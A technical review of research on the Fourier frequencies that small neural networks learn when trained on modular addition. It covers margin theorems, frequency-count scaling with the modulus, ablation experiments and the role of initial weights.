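He and colleagues found that larger representations had more neurons in one-hot networks trained on S4, the rearrangements of four objects. They attribute this to the initial weights, which contain more of a representation if its matrices are larger. This is compatible with the popularity of the tiny sign representation across S5 networks, because a small representation can appear in most networks and still have few neurons in each. In Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, 119 of the 128 neurons belonged to the standard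 representation and only seven to the sign representation.

### Inputs that favour some frequencies

The symmetry argument also assumes that the input encoding treats all frequencies alike. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin and colleagues, 2025) examines encodings that do not. Each encoding starts from a template, a list x of p values, and represents the number a by shifting the template a places. The network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons and must output the template shifted by a + b places. One-hot encoding is the special case where the template is a single 1 followed by zeros.

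The analysis starts from extremely small weights, so hardly any neuron affects the output at first. Learning then alternates between slow and fast phases.

1. In the slow phase, each inactive neuron turns towards the pattern that would reduce the remaining error fastest. This pattern is a wave at the frequency with the greatest Fourier strength |x̂(k)| in the template.
2. In the fast phase, a group of neurons at that frequency grows large enough to matter and fits that part of the template. The loss falls by |x̂(k)|²/p.
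3. The remaining problem has the same form but without that frequency, so the strongest frequency that is left comes next.

The network therefore learns frequencies in decreasing order of their strength in the template. The differences in timing can be large, because the lower bound on the waiting time is proportional to 1/|x̂(k)|³. If one frequency is half as strong as another, its lower bound is eight times as large.

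Kunin and colleagues tested this at p = 20 with 18 neurons and a template made of three waves. Frequencies 1, 3 and 5 had strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned all three in that order. The encoding determined when each frequency appeared. A numerical simulation of the theory closely followed the training curves.

A one-hot template has the same strength at every frequency, so the encoding gives the network no reason to learn one frequency before another. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to other finite groups, using encodings designed to make the network learn one feature at a time.

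### A fixed order of training pairs

The order of the training examples can also bias a network toward a particular frequency. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports an experiment that used a structured order called STRIDE. The strongest frequency in the embedding was 101 for all six seeds, even though each seed selected a different random set of 300,000 training pairs. A table with that many pairs has a modulus of at least 548 and more than 270 frequencies, so six matching results cannot reasonably be a coincidence.

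A structured order depends on how the numbers are labelled, so relabelling them would change the order of the pairs, and the second run would no longer be a copy of the first. Five of the six networks generalized within 700 epochs. The sixth stalled at a test accuracy of about 20–25%, but frequency 101 was still its strongest. The seed therefore affected whether the network generalized, but not which frequency became strongest.

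### Runs with the same seed

Two networks with the same seed can share frequencies just because they start from similar weights. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares two perceptrons and a transformer at p = 97, all trained with seed 0. One perceptron used ReLU and the other GELU, a smoother activation function. Frequencies 6 and 21 were among the five strongest in both perceptrons, while the transformer had an entirely different set.

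The paper suggests that the perceptrons share a solution, but the overlap in their frequencies could be chance. Two random sets of five out of 48 frequencies have at least two in common about 8% of the time, and the shared seed makes an overlap more likely. More seeds would be needed to tell whether perceptrons tend to use 6 and 21 more than other frequencies.

Two runs can end with different frequencies even when they share the same settings, seed and training pairs. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, the description published with a set of trained networks, reports two such transformer runs at p = 113. One ended with frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44 and a test accuracy of 100%. The other had the same four plus frequency 6, and reached 99.84%.

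575-lab attributes the difference to floating-point arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Graphics processors do not always add in the same order, and tiny differences can grow over 40,000 training steps.

This is only one pair of runs, but the results are very similar. The two sets share four frequencies, whereas independent sets of four and five would share about 0.36 on average. In the run that lost frequency 6, its share of the embedding's variance rose to 2.8% by epoch 9,000 and then fell to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. Rounding differences may therefore have determined whether this one borderline frequency survived, while the other four survived in both runs.

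## How many frequencies does the task need?

One frequency is enough to get every sum right, but the correct answer then scores so little above the others that the network needs very large weights and great precision. A few more frequencies widen the gap enough to avoid this. To keep the gap wide as the modulus p grows, the network needs a number of frequencies, K, that grows with log p, and a random set of roughly that size usually works. This gives a rough scale for K but does not explain why training stops at a particular number.

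### One frequency in principle and in practice

Wang and colleagues prove that any choice of frequencies can work, including the same frequency for every neuron. In their one-hidden-layer ReLU network, each neuron has waves at its prescribed frequency. The two input waves have independent random phases, and the output wave's phase is their sum. The probability that the network gives the right answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows, but the result does not give the number of neurons needed.

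At p = 113, a single frequency gives the closest wrong answers a score of 0.9985 when the correct answer scores 1. To reach a loss of 0.0000001, about what Nanda and colleagues measured in their main transformer, the network would have to multiply its one cosine by about 10,900. The transformer's five key frequencies, taken with equal weights, reach the same loss with a factor of about 7 each, or 36 in total. In a network with squaring neurons, where doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight, this 300-fold difference means the single-frequency network needs weights nearly seven times as large, which are hard to sustain under weight decay.

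In the main transformer, a sum of five cosines explains all but 5% of the variation in the logits. If the network had only one frequency, the correct answer's lead would be so small that errors of this size could easily put a wrong answer ahead. With five frequencies, the errors do little harm, although removing them still lowers the loss.

Some networks have a second problem with single frequencies. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that find the midpoint between the two inputs on the circle and read the sum from its position. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums but the same midpoint, the centre of the clock. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the network is still more likely to get nearly opposite pairs wrong.

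A circle with a different frequency can help, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. *The Clock and the Pizza* found such "accompanying" circles in trained networks. But they had little effect on the final predictions, so they do not explain why a finished network needs several frequencies.

The one-hot networks of He and colleagues have the same weakness. Their signal contains an unwanted factor, cos²(πk(a − b)/p), which falls to about 0.0002 for the worst pairs at p = 113. Wang and colleagues' construction avoids this because its two inputs have independent phases.

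### Frequencies that work well together

When the modulus is prime, all single frequencies are equally good, but some pairs are better than others. If p = 13 and we add the cosines of K frequencies with a weight of 1 each, the correct answer scores K, and the margin is K minus the highest wrong score.

| Frequencies | Highest wrong score | Margin | Margin divided by K |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
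| {1, 2} | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| {1, 3} | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| {1, 5} | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.57 | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 0.65 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| All six | −0.50 | 6.50 | 1.08 |

Frequency 1 gives its highest wrong scores, 0.89, to the two neighbours of the correct answer. Adding frequency 2 gives each neighbour another 0.57, so their scores stay high, at 1.45. Adding frequency 5 instead gives each neighbour −0.75, which nearly cancels its score from frequency 1. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then two or three places from the correct one, and each totals only 0.69.

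The 15 possible pairs fall into three groups, with the same margins as {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 5} respectively. The weakest group consists of the pairs in which one frequency is double the other, ignoring sign. This supports McCracken and colleagues' suggestion that such pairs are rare at modulus 91 because their two frequencies favour the same wrong answers.

The last column of the table gives the fairest comparison, because the total weight on the cosines would otherwise grow with K. Extra frequencies help by making the wrong answers' scores more even. They don't improve the correct answer's average lead over the wrong answers. For any single frequency at p = 13, the 12 wrong scores add up to −1, so that average is always 13/12, or about 1.08, per unit of weight. With all six frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5, so the smallest lead equals the average, which is the highest it can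 be. This gives an intuition for the maximum-margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues.

The same calculation gives the main transformer's frequencies, {14, 35, 41, 42, 52}, a margin of about 2.41 at p = 113 with equal weights, or 0.48 per frequency. A single frequency has a margin of 0.0015. With all five frequencies, the strongest wrong answers are 16 places away from the correct one.

### Why logarithmically many random frequencies are enough

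A wrong answer can rival the correct one only if it scores highly at most of the frequencies in use. If we choose K frequencies at random, the probability that a given wrong answer does this shrinks exponentially as K grows. The number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p, so a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to rule them all out with high probability.

McCracken and colleagues state this as a theorem. It assumes that the network draws K frequencies at random and gives them equal weights. It has two adjustable quantities, δ, the required margin per frequency, and ρ, the required probability of success. If

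K > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then the margin exceeds δK with probability at least ρ. Setting δ = π/e³, about 0.156, and ρ = 1/2 reduces the condition to K > ln p. At p = 113, ln p is 4.7, so the theorem asks for five frequencies.

The proof starts from the gap between the correct answer and a wrong answer d places away. Each frequency k contributes 1 − cos(2πkd/p) to this gap. McCracken and colleagues replace 1 − cos x with x²/2, which turns the gap into a squared distance in K-dimensional space. The margin is too small only if certain points fall inside small balls in this space, and the total volume of the balls gives the probability of failure.

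But x²/2 is always larger than 1 − cos x, except at zero. At half a turn, x²/2 is about 4.9, while 1 − cos x is 2. A set of frequencies can therefore pass the simplified test and fail the real one. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is poor for large angles. They expect the smallest gaps to come from small angles, where the approximation is better, and they call the argument a heuristic.

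The heuristic works well for small margins. With five frequencies at p = 113 and δ = 0.156, the volume estimate gives a success rate of about 91%. The final formula gives only 50% because a later approximation in the proof is conservative. The formula fails for large margins. With δ = 0.9 and ρ = 1/2, it gives 38 frequencies, but a normal approximation puts the chance of success for 38 independent draws below one in a thousand.

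A different argument avoids the approximation altogether:

1. Fix a wrong answer d places from the correct one, and draw K frequencies independently and evenly from the (p − 1)/2 available. Each contributes a cosine between −1 and 1 to the wrong answer's score, with an average of −1/(p − 1).
2. The wrong answer comes within δK of the correct one only if these cosines add up to at least (1 − δ)K. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded random numbers can rise far above its average. Here it gives a probability of at most exp(−K(1 − δ)²/2).
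3. Answers d places above and d places below the correct one have the same score, so there are only (p − 1)/2 distances to check. The probability that any of them causes a failure is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, (p − 1)/2 · exp(−K(1 − δ)²/2).
4. This total is no more than 1 − ρ if

K ≥ 2 ln((p − 1)/(2(1 − ρ))) / (1 − δ)².

This condition guarantees a margin above δK with probability at least ρ. For p = 113, δ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.5, it requires 14 frequencies, compared with five from the heuristic. It requires more because the guarantee uses only the range and average of the cosines. Fewer frequencies can be enough, since the main transformer uses five. The required number still grows only logarithmically with p. At p = 4,999, about 44 times as large, it is 24.

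McCracken and colleagues conclude that if the number of frequencies grows with log p, the margin also grows with log p. Part of this growth comes from adding more cosines without making each one smaller. If their total weight is held fixed instead, the margin stays roughly constant as p grows, whereas the margin of a single frequency shrinks like 1/p².

### Why the number has to grow with the modulus

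A fixed number of frequencies cannot keep this margin constant as p grows. Each of the p numbers has a position on each of the K circles, so we can treat it as a point in a K-dimensional space. Adding more points makes the space more crowded, and eventually two numbers are close together on every circle. If they differ by d, a wrong answer that differs from the correct one by d scores almost as high.

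Counting how many points fit into the space turns this into a limit. For any K frequencies, however well chosen, the margin per frequency is at most

2π² / p^(2/K).

With K = 1, this limit is 2π²/p², the approximate margin of a single frequency. With two frequencies at p = 113, it is about 0.17. At p = 4,999, it is about 0.07 with three frequencies and 0.28 with four. To keep the margin per frequency above a fixed δ, a network therefore needs at least 2 ln p / ln(2π²/δ) frequencies. Logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies is both necessary and sufficient for a steady margin, but correct answers do not require it.

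McCracken and colleagues also measured larger average margins in networks that had learned more frequencies. They grouped trained perceptrons with an embedding and one hidden layer by number of frequencies, and those with only one had an average margin of about 2.8. These averages are over all input pairs, so some pairs can have much smaller margins. Training determined how many frequencies each network used, so other differences between the networks may have contributed to the larger margins.

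### Removing frequencies from trained networks

Ding and colleagues tested whether one circle was enough for the task. At p = 59, they removed all but one, two or three circles and tracked the test loss over 30,000 training steps. With one circle, the network could not do the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it came close to zero.

The test doesn't show that the task needs three circles, because it leaves the hidden layers unchanged, and those layers had adapted to all of the network's circles together. Ding and colleagues point out that one circle would be enough for a network that adds angles exactly. When they retrained a network from an embedding reduced to its two strongest frequencies, those two were enough.

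The one-hot network of Sager and colleagues depends on more frequencies, although its modulus is only 31 and 15 frequencies are available. The researchers kept only some frequencies in the input weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. They also tested networks trained with "credit equalization", which gives every neuron in the first hidden layer a gradient of the same size. The table shows the average test accuracy over five seeds.

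| Frequencies kept | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, strongest frequencies | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard training, random frequencies | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% | 76% | 90% |
| Credit equalization, strongest frequencies | 14% | 42% | 69% | 86% | 93% | 96% |

The standard network needed roughly its eight strongest frequencies to reach 97% accuracy. Randomly chosen frequencies gave much lower accuracy because the later layers depended mainly on the strong ones. The theorem also involves a random choice, but there the rest of the network fits whichever frequencies we draw.

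The two networks had the same task and architecture, but the one trained with credit equalization needed more frequencies to reach the same accuracy. The test therefore measures how a particular network spreads its computation across frequencies, and the result can be much higher than the number the task requires.

Rangamani's recurrent network kept perfect accuracy with four of its six frequencies but failed almost completely with one, even though one is enough in principle. A single frequency gives the correct answer only a tiny lead over other answers, and the remaining weights were presumably not precise enough to preserve it.

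### Building networks with a chosen number of frequencies

He and colleagues avoided the problem of adapted layers by setting the weights by hand. At p = 23, where 11 frequencies are available, they gave each neuron a perfect wave, spread the phases evenly within each frequency and kept every neuron's scale the same. They then averaged the loss over all possible sets of frequencies of a given size.

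| Frequencies | Average loss | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – |

Assigning equal probability to all 23 answers would give a loss of 3.14. The loss again differs between sets of the same size, so the combination of frequencies matters. With eight frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss is more than three times the average, so a few poor sets must account for much of that average.

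He et al. say that every network has 128 neurons, but the published losses suggest that the networks with fewer frequencies had fewer active neurons. If all 128 neurons shared one frequency, the paper's formula would give a loss of about 0.55. The reported loss of 1.64 matches a network with 11 or 12 neurons, which is how many each frequency gets when 128 neurons are split evenly among 11 frequencies.

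The experiment seems to hold the number of neurons per frequency fixed, so adding frequencies also adds neurons. The standard deviation of the loss for single frequencies supports this reading. Relabelling the numbers turns any single-frequency network into any other, so networks with the same number of neurons should all have the same loss. The reported standard deviation is about 0.02, which is what a mixture of networks with 11 and 12 neurons would produce.

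This makes a single frequency look worse than it would with the full set of neurons. The conclusion still holds because 0.55 is far higher than 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Nearly two-thirds of the 0.55 comes from pairs that lie almost opposite each other on the circle, where the signal is weak.

Using all the frequencies does not completely remove this weakness. He et al. prove that with squaring neurons, shared input weights and evenly spread phases, the logits also have false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the correct peak. For 9 + 7 modulo 13, the correct answer is 3 and the false peaks are at 5 and 1. The correct answer therefore leads by only half as much as it would with clean cosines. The network still gets every answer right, and it can reduce the loss further by increasing its weights.

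### Why a sufficient number does not determine K

The match between ln p and the number of frequencies in trained networks depends on δ and ρ, and McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values describe real networks. With ρ = 1/2 and p = 113, the formula gives about 3 frequencies for δ = 0.05 and about 11 for δ = 0.5. The theorem predicts how the number of frequencies grows with p much better than it predicts the number itself.

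It also does not explain why training would stop once a comfortable margin is available. For a fixed total weight on the cosines, the full set of frequencies still has the largest margin, yet networks with an embedding keep only a few. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why these networks differ from one-hot networks with a single hidden layer, and their theorem does not specify how many neurons each frequency needs.

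## Why does theory predict that every frequency is used?

To get the largest possible margin, a network must give all the wrong answers the same score, which requires using every frequency. Morwani and colleagues proved this for networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer of squaring neurons. Their theorem describes the weights that would give such a network the largest margin, and the result depends on how we measure the total size of the weights.

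### An explicit network with every frequency

Gromov wrote down weights that solve modular addition without training. Each hidden neuron is a squaring neuron with one frequency, k. Its two input phases, φ₁ and φ₂, are random, and its output phase is φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

At the correct answer, the wanted term cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) equals 1 in every neuron, so its sum over N neurons grows in proportion to N. The short proof in *To grok or not to grok* (2023) relies on every other term keeping a random phase, so the sums of those terms typically grow only like √N.

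Each neuron uses the next frequency in order, and the sequence repeats if there are more neurons than frequencies. Extra neurons therefore improve the cancellation without adding new frequencies. The wanted cosines, summed over all the frequencies, equal (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −1/2 for every wrong one.

This shape suits the loss that Gromov used for training, mean squared error, which compares the outputs with a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all the others. The target is also a spike, so it contains every frequency at equal strength. Each frequency the network lacks leaves 2/p of the target's squared size unexplained. At p = 113, a network with only five frequencies would leave about 90% of that squared size unexplained, even if it got every answer right.

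Gromov's trained networks closely matched the explicit solution. Their weights were waves, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the explicit solution needs, because trained phases can cancel better than random ones.

The same weights also work with ReLU neurons, although Gromov has no proof of this. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) tested the construction with 40 random seeds at several widths. With 512 neurons, accuracy was above 99.8% for both squaring and ReLU neurons. For ReLU, square waves in the input weights gave higher accuracy than cosines at every width.

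An explicit solution does not show that a network needs all its frequencies, and Wang and colleagues proved that other choices work too. Most experiments on frequency choice also use cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the differences between logits and does not require a particular target shape. For this loss, the argument for using every frequency is based on the margin.

### What the maximum-margin theorem assumes

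The theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, one-hot inputs and no biases, and it counts all p² input pairs. Each neuron has three lists of weights: u for the first input, v for the second and w for the answers. The logit of answer c is

Σ (u(a) + v(b))² · w(c), summed over the neurons.

The size r of a neuron is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Morwani and colleagues measure the size of the whole network by adding up r³ over all neurons and taking the cube root. The theorem identifies the networks of size 1 with the largest margin.

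Morwani and colleagues chose the cubic measure because it lets them combine the best neurons in any proportion. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its contribution to the logits and r³ by eight. We can therefore replace one neuron of size 1 with eight copies of size 1/2 without changing the logits or the sum of cubes, whereas the sum of squares would double.

According to the theorem, the largest possible margin is

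√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

Any network that reaches it has two properties:

1. In each neuron, u, v and w are waves of equal height at a single frequency, and the phase of w is the sum of the phases of u and v.
2. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 has at least one neuron.

At p = 71 the largest margin is about 0.00046. It is so small because the network has a total size of only 1.

### Why the best neuron has one frequency

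The margin is hard to maximize directly because it depends on the worst input pair and the highest-scoring wrong answer. Morwani and colleagues start with an easier quantity, the correct answer's lead in score over the average wrong answer, averaged over all input pairs. This average lead is never smaller than the margin. It is also a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so we can look for the best single neuron.

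Expanding (u(a) + v(b))² gives u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The first two terms each involve only one input. Averaged over all pairs, they raise the correct answer and the wrong answers equally, so only the product of the two inputs matters. In terms of Fourier strengths and phases, a neuron's average lead is

4/((p − 1)p²) · Σ |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(θᵤ(k) + θᵥ(k) − θ_w(k)),

where the sum runs over the frequencies and the θs are the phases of the three lists of weights. For a neuron of fixed size, we can maximize this in three steps:

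1. Choose the phases so that θ_w = θᵤ + θᵥ. Every cosine is then 1.
2. At each frequency, give the three lists equal strength. For a fixed sum of squares, the product of three numbers is largest when they are equal.
3. Put everything into one frequency. A frequency with a share s of the neuron's squared size contributes in proportion to s^(3/2). A single frequency with the whole share gives 1, two equal frequencies give 0.71 in total, and 35 equal frequencies give only 0.17.

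No factor in the formula favours a particular k, so all (p − 1)/2 frequencies tie. A network whose neurons all share one frequency would have the same average lead as a network that uses them all.

The third step also explains why a lookup table has a small margin. Morwani and colleagues describe a network that stores each entry of the addition table separately, using two neurons per input pair, or 2p² in total. Each neuron has one nonzero weight per list, so its weights contain every frequency equally. Even with its weights balanced as well as possible, this network's margin at p = 71 is only about one-sixth of the maximum.

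### Why all the frequencies must appear

The margin equals the average lead only if every input pair has the same lead and all the wrong answers tie. A network that reaches the maximum must therefore give all the wrong answers the same logit and the correct answer a higher one.

Morwani and colleagues build such a network from blocks of eight neurons, with one block per frequency. Writing A, B and C for the angles of a, b and c, cos(A + B − C) expands into four terms, each a product of three sines or cosines. Two squaring neurons can produce a product xyz, because

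(x + y)²z − (x − y)²z = 4xyz.

Four products take eight neurons, and (p − 1)/2 blocks take 4(p − 1), or 280 neurons at p = 71. Up to a common factor, the correct answer then scores 35 and every wrong answer −0.5. (The paper prints 0 for the wrong answers, but the proof only needs them to be equal.)

The last step is to show that no network can reach the same margin with fewer frequencies. For any one input pair, the logits form a list of p numbers, one for each answer. Each neuron adds a multiple of its output wave, which has a single frequency, to this list. A spike on a flat background contains every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. If no neuron has frequency k, the list cannot contain that frequency, so the list cannot be a spike. Morwani and colleagues apply the Fourier transform to a, b and c together, but applying it to c alone is enough for this conclusion.

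The spike contains all the frequencies at equal strength, so the theorem's conditions also require the network to give each frequency equal weight. The cubed sizes of the neurons using each frequency must add up to the same total, although the number of neurons can differ between frequencies.

Leaving out a single frequency lowers the margin only slightly when p is large. With equal weights, dropping one of the six frequencies at p = 13 lowers the margin per frequency from 1.08 to 0.91, but dropping one of the 56 at p = 113 lowers it by less than 2%.

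### Experiments at modulus 71

Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction on two networks with 500 hidden neurons at p = 71. One had squaring neurons and a small penalty on the cubic measure of size. The other had ReLU neurons and a small penalty on the ordinary sum of squares. They trained both for 40,000 steps of gradient descent. Late in training, the gradient shrinks exponentially, so they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2.

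The squaring network's margin approached the theoretical maximum. In nearly all its neurons, one frequency accounted for almost all of the squared Fourier strength of the input weights. In the ReLU network, this share was mostly around 90%, so its waves were slightly less pure.

Counting the neurons at each frequency confirms what the margin implies. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, with about 14 at each.

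### More than two summands

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of n numbers modulo p. Each neuron now adds n input weights and raises the total to the nth power. Doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its contribution by 2^(n+1), so the matching measure of size adds up the (n + 1)th powers of the neurons' sizes. The largest margin becomes

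2 · n! / ((2n + 2)^((n+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((n−1)/2)),

which agrees with the earlier formula when n = 2. Again, every neuron in an optimal network has one frequency, and every frequency appears.

The construction uses 2^(2n−2) · (p − 1) neurons across all frequencies, so each additional summand quadruples the number. For each frequency, the cosine of the sum of n angles minus the answer's angle expands into 2ⁿ products, and each product takes 2^(n−1) neurons. Li and colleagues note that fewer neurons might be enough.

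They tested the prediction with exactly this number of neurons:

| Summands | Modulus | Frequencies available | Neurons | Neurons per frequency if even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 48 | 1,536 | 32 |
| 4 | 47 | 23 | 2,944 | 128 |
| 5 | 23 | 11 | 5,632 | 512 |

In all three cases, almost every neuron ended up with one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all available frequencies. The networks trained on only half of the possible inputs, which for four summands is about 2.4 million of 4.9 million. The theorem assumes the complete set, so these results suggest that its prediction can still hold when some inputs are missing.

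*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives an explicit Gromov-style solution for many summands and compares it with a network trained on four summands at p = 11. The network had 5,000 neurons, also trained on half the data, and learned periodic weights similar to those in the solution.

### Full diversification

He and colleagues describe the full set of frequencies from the point of view of a trained network. They call a network fully diversified if it meets three conditions:

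1. Every frequency has the same number of neurons, N.
2. Every neuron contributes with the same strength, which is the square of its input wave's height times the height of its output wave.
3. Within each frequency, the input phases φ are balanced, so that waves with phases 2φ or 4φ cancel when we add them up over the neurons.

The conditions idealize what the researchers saw in their trained ReLU networks. For instance, random initial weights give each frequency roughly, but not exactly, the same number of neurons.

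Unlike the networks in the maximum-margin theorem, their networks use the same weights for both inputs, so a neuron has only one input phase φ, and its output phase is 2φ. Squaring the wave of a alone produces a wave at twice the angle of a, also with phase 2φ. Because this matches the output phase, the term does not cancel across neurons and causes the false peak at the answer 2a. The wave of b causes the one at 2b in the same way. With separate input weights, the term from a has phase 2φ₁ and the output has phase φ₁ + φ₂. The difference, φ₁ − φ₂, varies from neuron to neuron, so the false peaks can cancel.

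For a fully diversified network with squaring neurons and aligned phases, He and colleagues prove that the logits are proportional to

−1 + p/2 at c = a + b, plus p/4 at c = 2a, plus p/4 at c = 2b,

where the −1 applies to every answer. For 3 + 5 at p = 23, the correct answer 8 scores 10.5, the false peaks at 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all other answers score −1.

The false peaks never exceed the peak at the correct answer. Because p is odd, they coincide only if a = b, and then both fall on the correct answer, making its lead four times as large as usual. For all other pairs, the false peaks fall on different answers, so they cannot add up. At p = 23, a lead of 10 in the logits keeps the total probability of the wrong answers below about 0.001.

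A network with shared input weights cannot reach the maximum margin of Morwani and colleagues, because its wrong answers do not all get the same score. The full set of frequencies is still the best choice if the phases cancel properly. In that case, the correct answer leads the answer 2a by half as much as clean cosines would make it lead an answer 2(a − b) places away. As a and b vary, this distance takes every nonzero value modulo p, so the smallest lead is at most half the clean margin, which is the smallest lead that clean cosines would give. The full set, with equal weights, gives the largest clean margin.

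The phases matter as much as the frequencies. In another test with their hand-built networks at p = 23, He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies but restricted the phases to part of the circle. The middle row of the table shows the calculated fraction of a wave with phase 2φ that remains when the phases are spread evenly over each range. A value of 1 would mean no cancellation.

| Range of phases | 0 to 0.4π | 0 to 0.8π | 0 to 1.2π | 0 to 1.6π | 0 to 2π |
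|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder at phase 2φ | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Loss | 4.82 | 0.0020 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With the narrowest range, the loss is higher than 3.14, the loss from guessing evenly, even though every frequency is present. The loss also rises from 1.2π to 1.6π, which the remainder explains because it is also larger at 1.6π.

These results show how a fully diversified network computes its answers. They do not show that training must produce one.

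### What the theorem does not cover

The maximum-margin theorem describes the weights with the largest margin. To connect these weights to training, Morwani and colleagues rely on a 2019 result by Wei and colleagues about networks trained with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on weight size. As the penalty's strength approaches zero, the margin of the weights that minimize the loss plus the penalty, measured at a fixed total size, approaches the maximum. With weight decay of a fixed, nonzero strength, the minimizing weights may have a smaller margin.

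For squaring neurons, the prediction also depends on measuring a network's size by the sum of cubes. Ordinary weight decay acts on the sum of squares, which penalizes many small squaring neurons more than a few large ones. Suppose two ideal networks at p = 113 produce clean cosines and have equally many neurons per frequency, all of the same size. One uses all 56 frequencies, and the other uses the five from the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues. If we measure size by the sum of cubes, the network with all 56 has about twice the margin of the other. If we use the sum of squares, the network with five has a margin about 60% larger.

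Doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron, by contrast, multiplies its contribution by four, so the matching measure is the ordinary sum of squares. This may be why the ReLU network at p = 71 also used every frequency, but it is not a proof. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, say that no explicit solution exists for trained ReLU networks. They trained such networks at p = 113 on half of the pairs, with some labels deliberately wrong. In each neuron, the phases of the dominant waves still approximately followed the rule from the theorem.

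Training may also fail to reach the best weights. Morwani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in training without a penalty, the proportions between the weights settle towards a solution once the loss is low enough. This solution meets the basic conditions for a maximum margin, but its margin may not be the largest possible. In experiments by He and colleagues, training with squaring neurons was often unstable. The few neurons whose phases started out well aligned grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. He and colleagues suggest that normalizing the gradient can reduce the problem.

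The proof also needs the complete addition table. The terms u(a)² and v(b)² drop out of the average lead because every a is paired equally often with every b. A random training sample breaks this balance, and the margin on the training pairs does not constrain the pairs left out.

If the embedding is trainable, an earlier step of the proof no longer works. All the neurons read the same embedding table, so each circle in it adds to the network's size only once, however many neurons use it. The size is then no longer a sum of separate contributions from each neuron, and we cannot find the best neuron on its own. A second hidden layer causes a different problem because it transforms the first layer's outputs again, so the logits are no longer a sum over the first layer's neurons, each with its own output wave.

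These two changes, an embedding and extra depth, also accompany small sets of frequencies in experiments. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues does have enough neurons for the theorem, which requires 448 at p = 113.

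## Can the surviving frequencies be predicted from the initial weights?

The surviving frequencies can be partly predicted from the initial weights. In networks with a trainable embedding, frequencies that start out stronger are more likely to survive training, and raising a frequency's initial strength by hand makes it survive more often. But two networks that start from the same embedding can end up with different frequencies.

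When the modulus is prime, the value of k doesn't help predict whether frequency k will survive, so a prediction has to come from the starting weights or the training data. Ding and colleagues tried to predict survival from the embedding. They compare frequencies to species that compete for limited resources, and their "survival of the fittest" hypothesis is that the frequencies with the largest strength and the fastest early growth survive.

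### How unequal the frequencies are at the start

Ding and colleagues train perceptrons on addition modulo p = 59. Each perceptron has 128 embedding entries per number and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and it usually keeps three to five of the 29 frequencies. They train with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.5, using AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately.

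The embedding starts as random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which determines how much the frequencies typically differ before training. A frequency's squared Fourier strength averages 59 × 128 = 7,552, with a standard deviation of about 9% of that. The strongest of the 29 frequencies typically starts about 19% above the average and only about 4% above the second strongest.

These leads are tiny compared with the final differences, when most frequencies have almost vanished. Under the standard AdamW rule, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.995 at every step, so a frequency that gets no support from the training data loses about 1% of its squared strength per step. After 1,000 steps, less than 1/20,000 of it is left. At that rate, a frequency with a 19% lead takes only about 17 more steps to decay to the same level, so the lead can only matter if it helps the frequency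 grow.

All 29 circles are available to the later layers from the start. Each number has 128 random entries and there are only 59 numbers, so for any frequency, some weighted sum of the embedding's columns is a perfect wave. Ding and colleagues checked this by freezing random embeddings of different sizes and training only the later layers. The test loss was sharply lower once the embedding had more entries per number than there were numbers.

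### Initial strength and survival

Ding and colleagues generated ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new hidden-layer weights and a new training sample every time. A frequency's survival rate, the share of these runs in which it survived, rose roughly linearly with its initial squared strength (correlation 0.85).

Squaring the correlation gives 0.72, so initial strength accounts for about 72% of the variation in survival rates. Part of the remaining variation is sampling noise. For a frequency with a roughly average survival rate of 14%, a rate measured over 50 runs has a standard error of about five percentage points.

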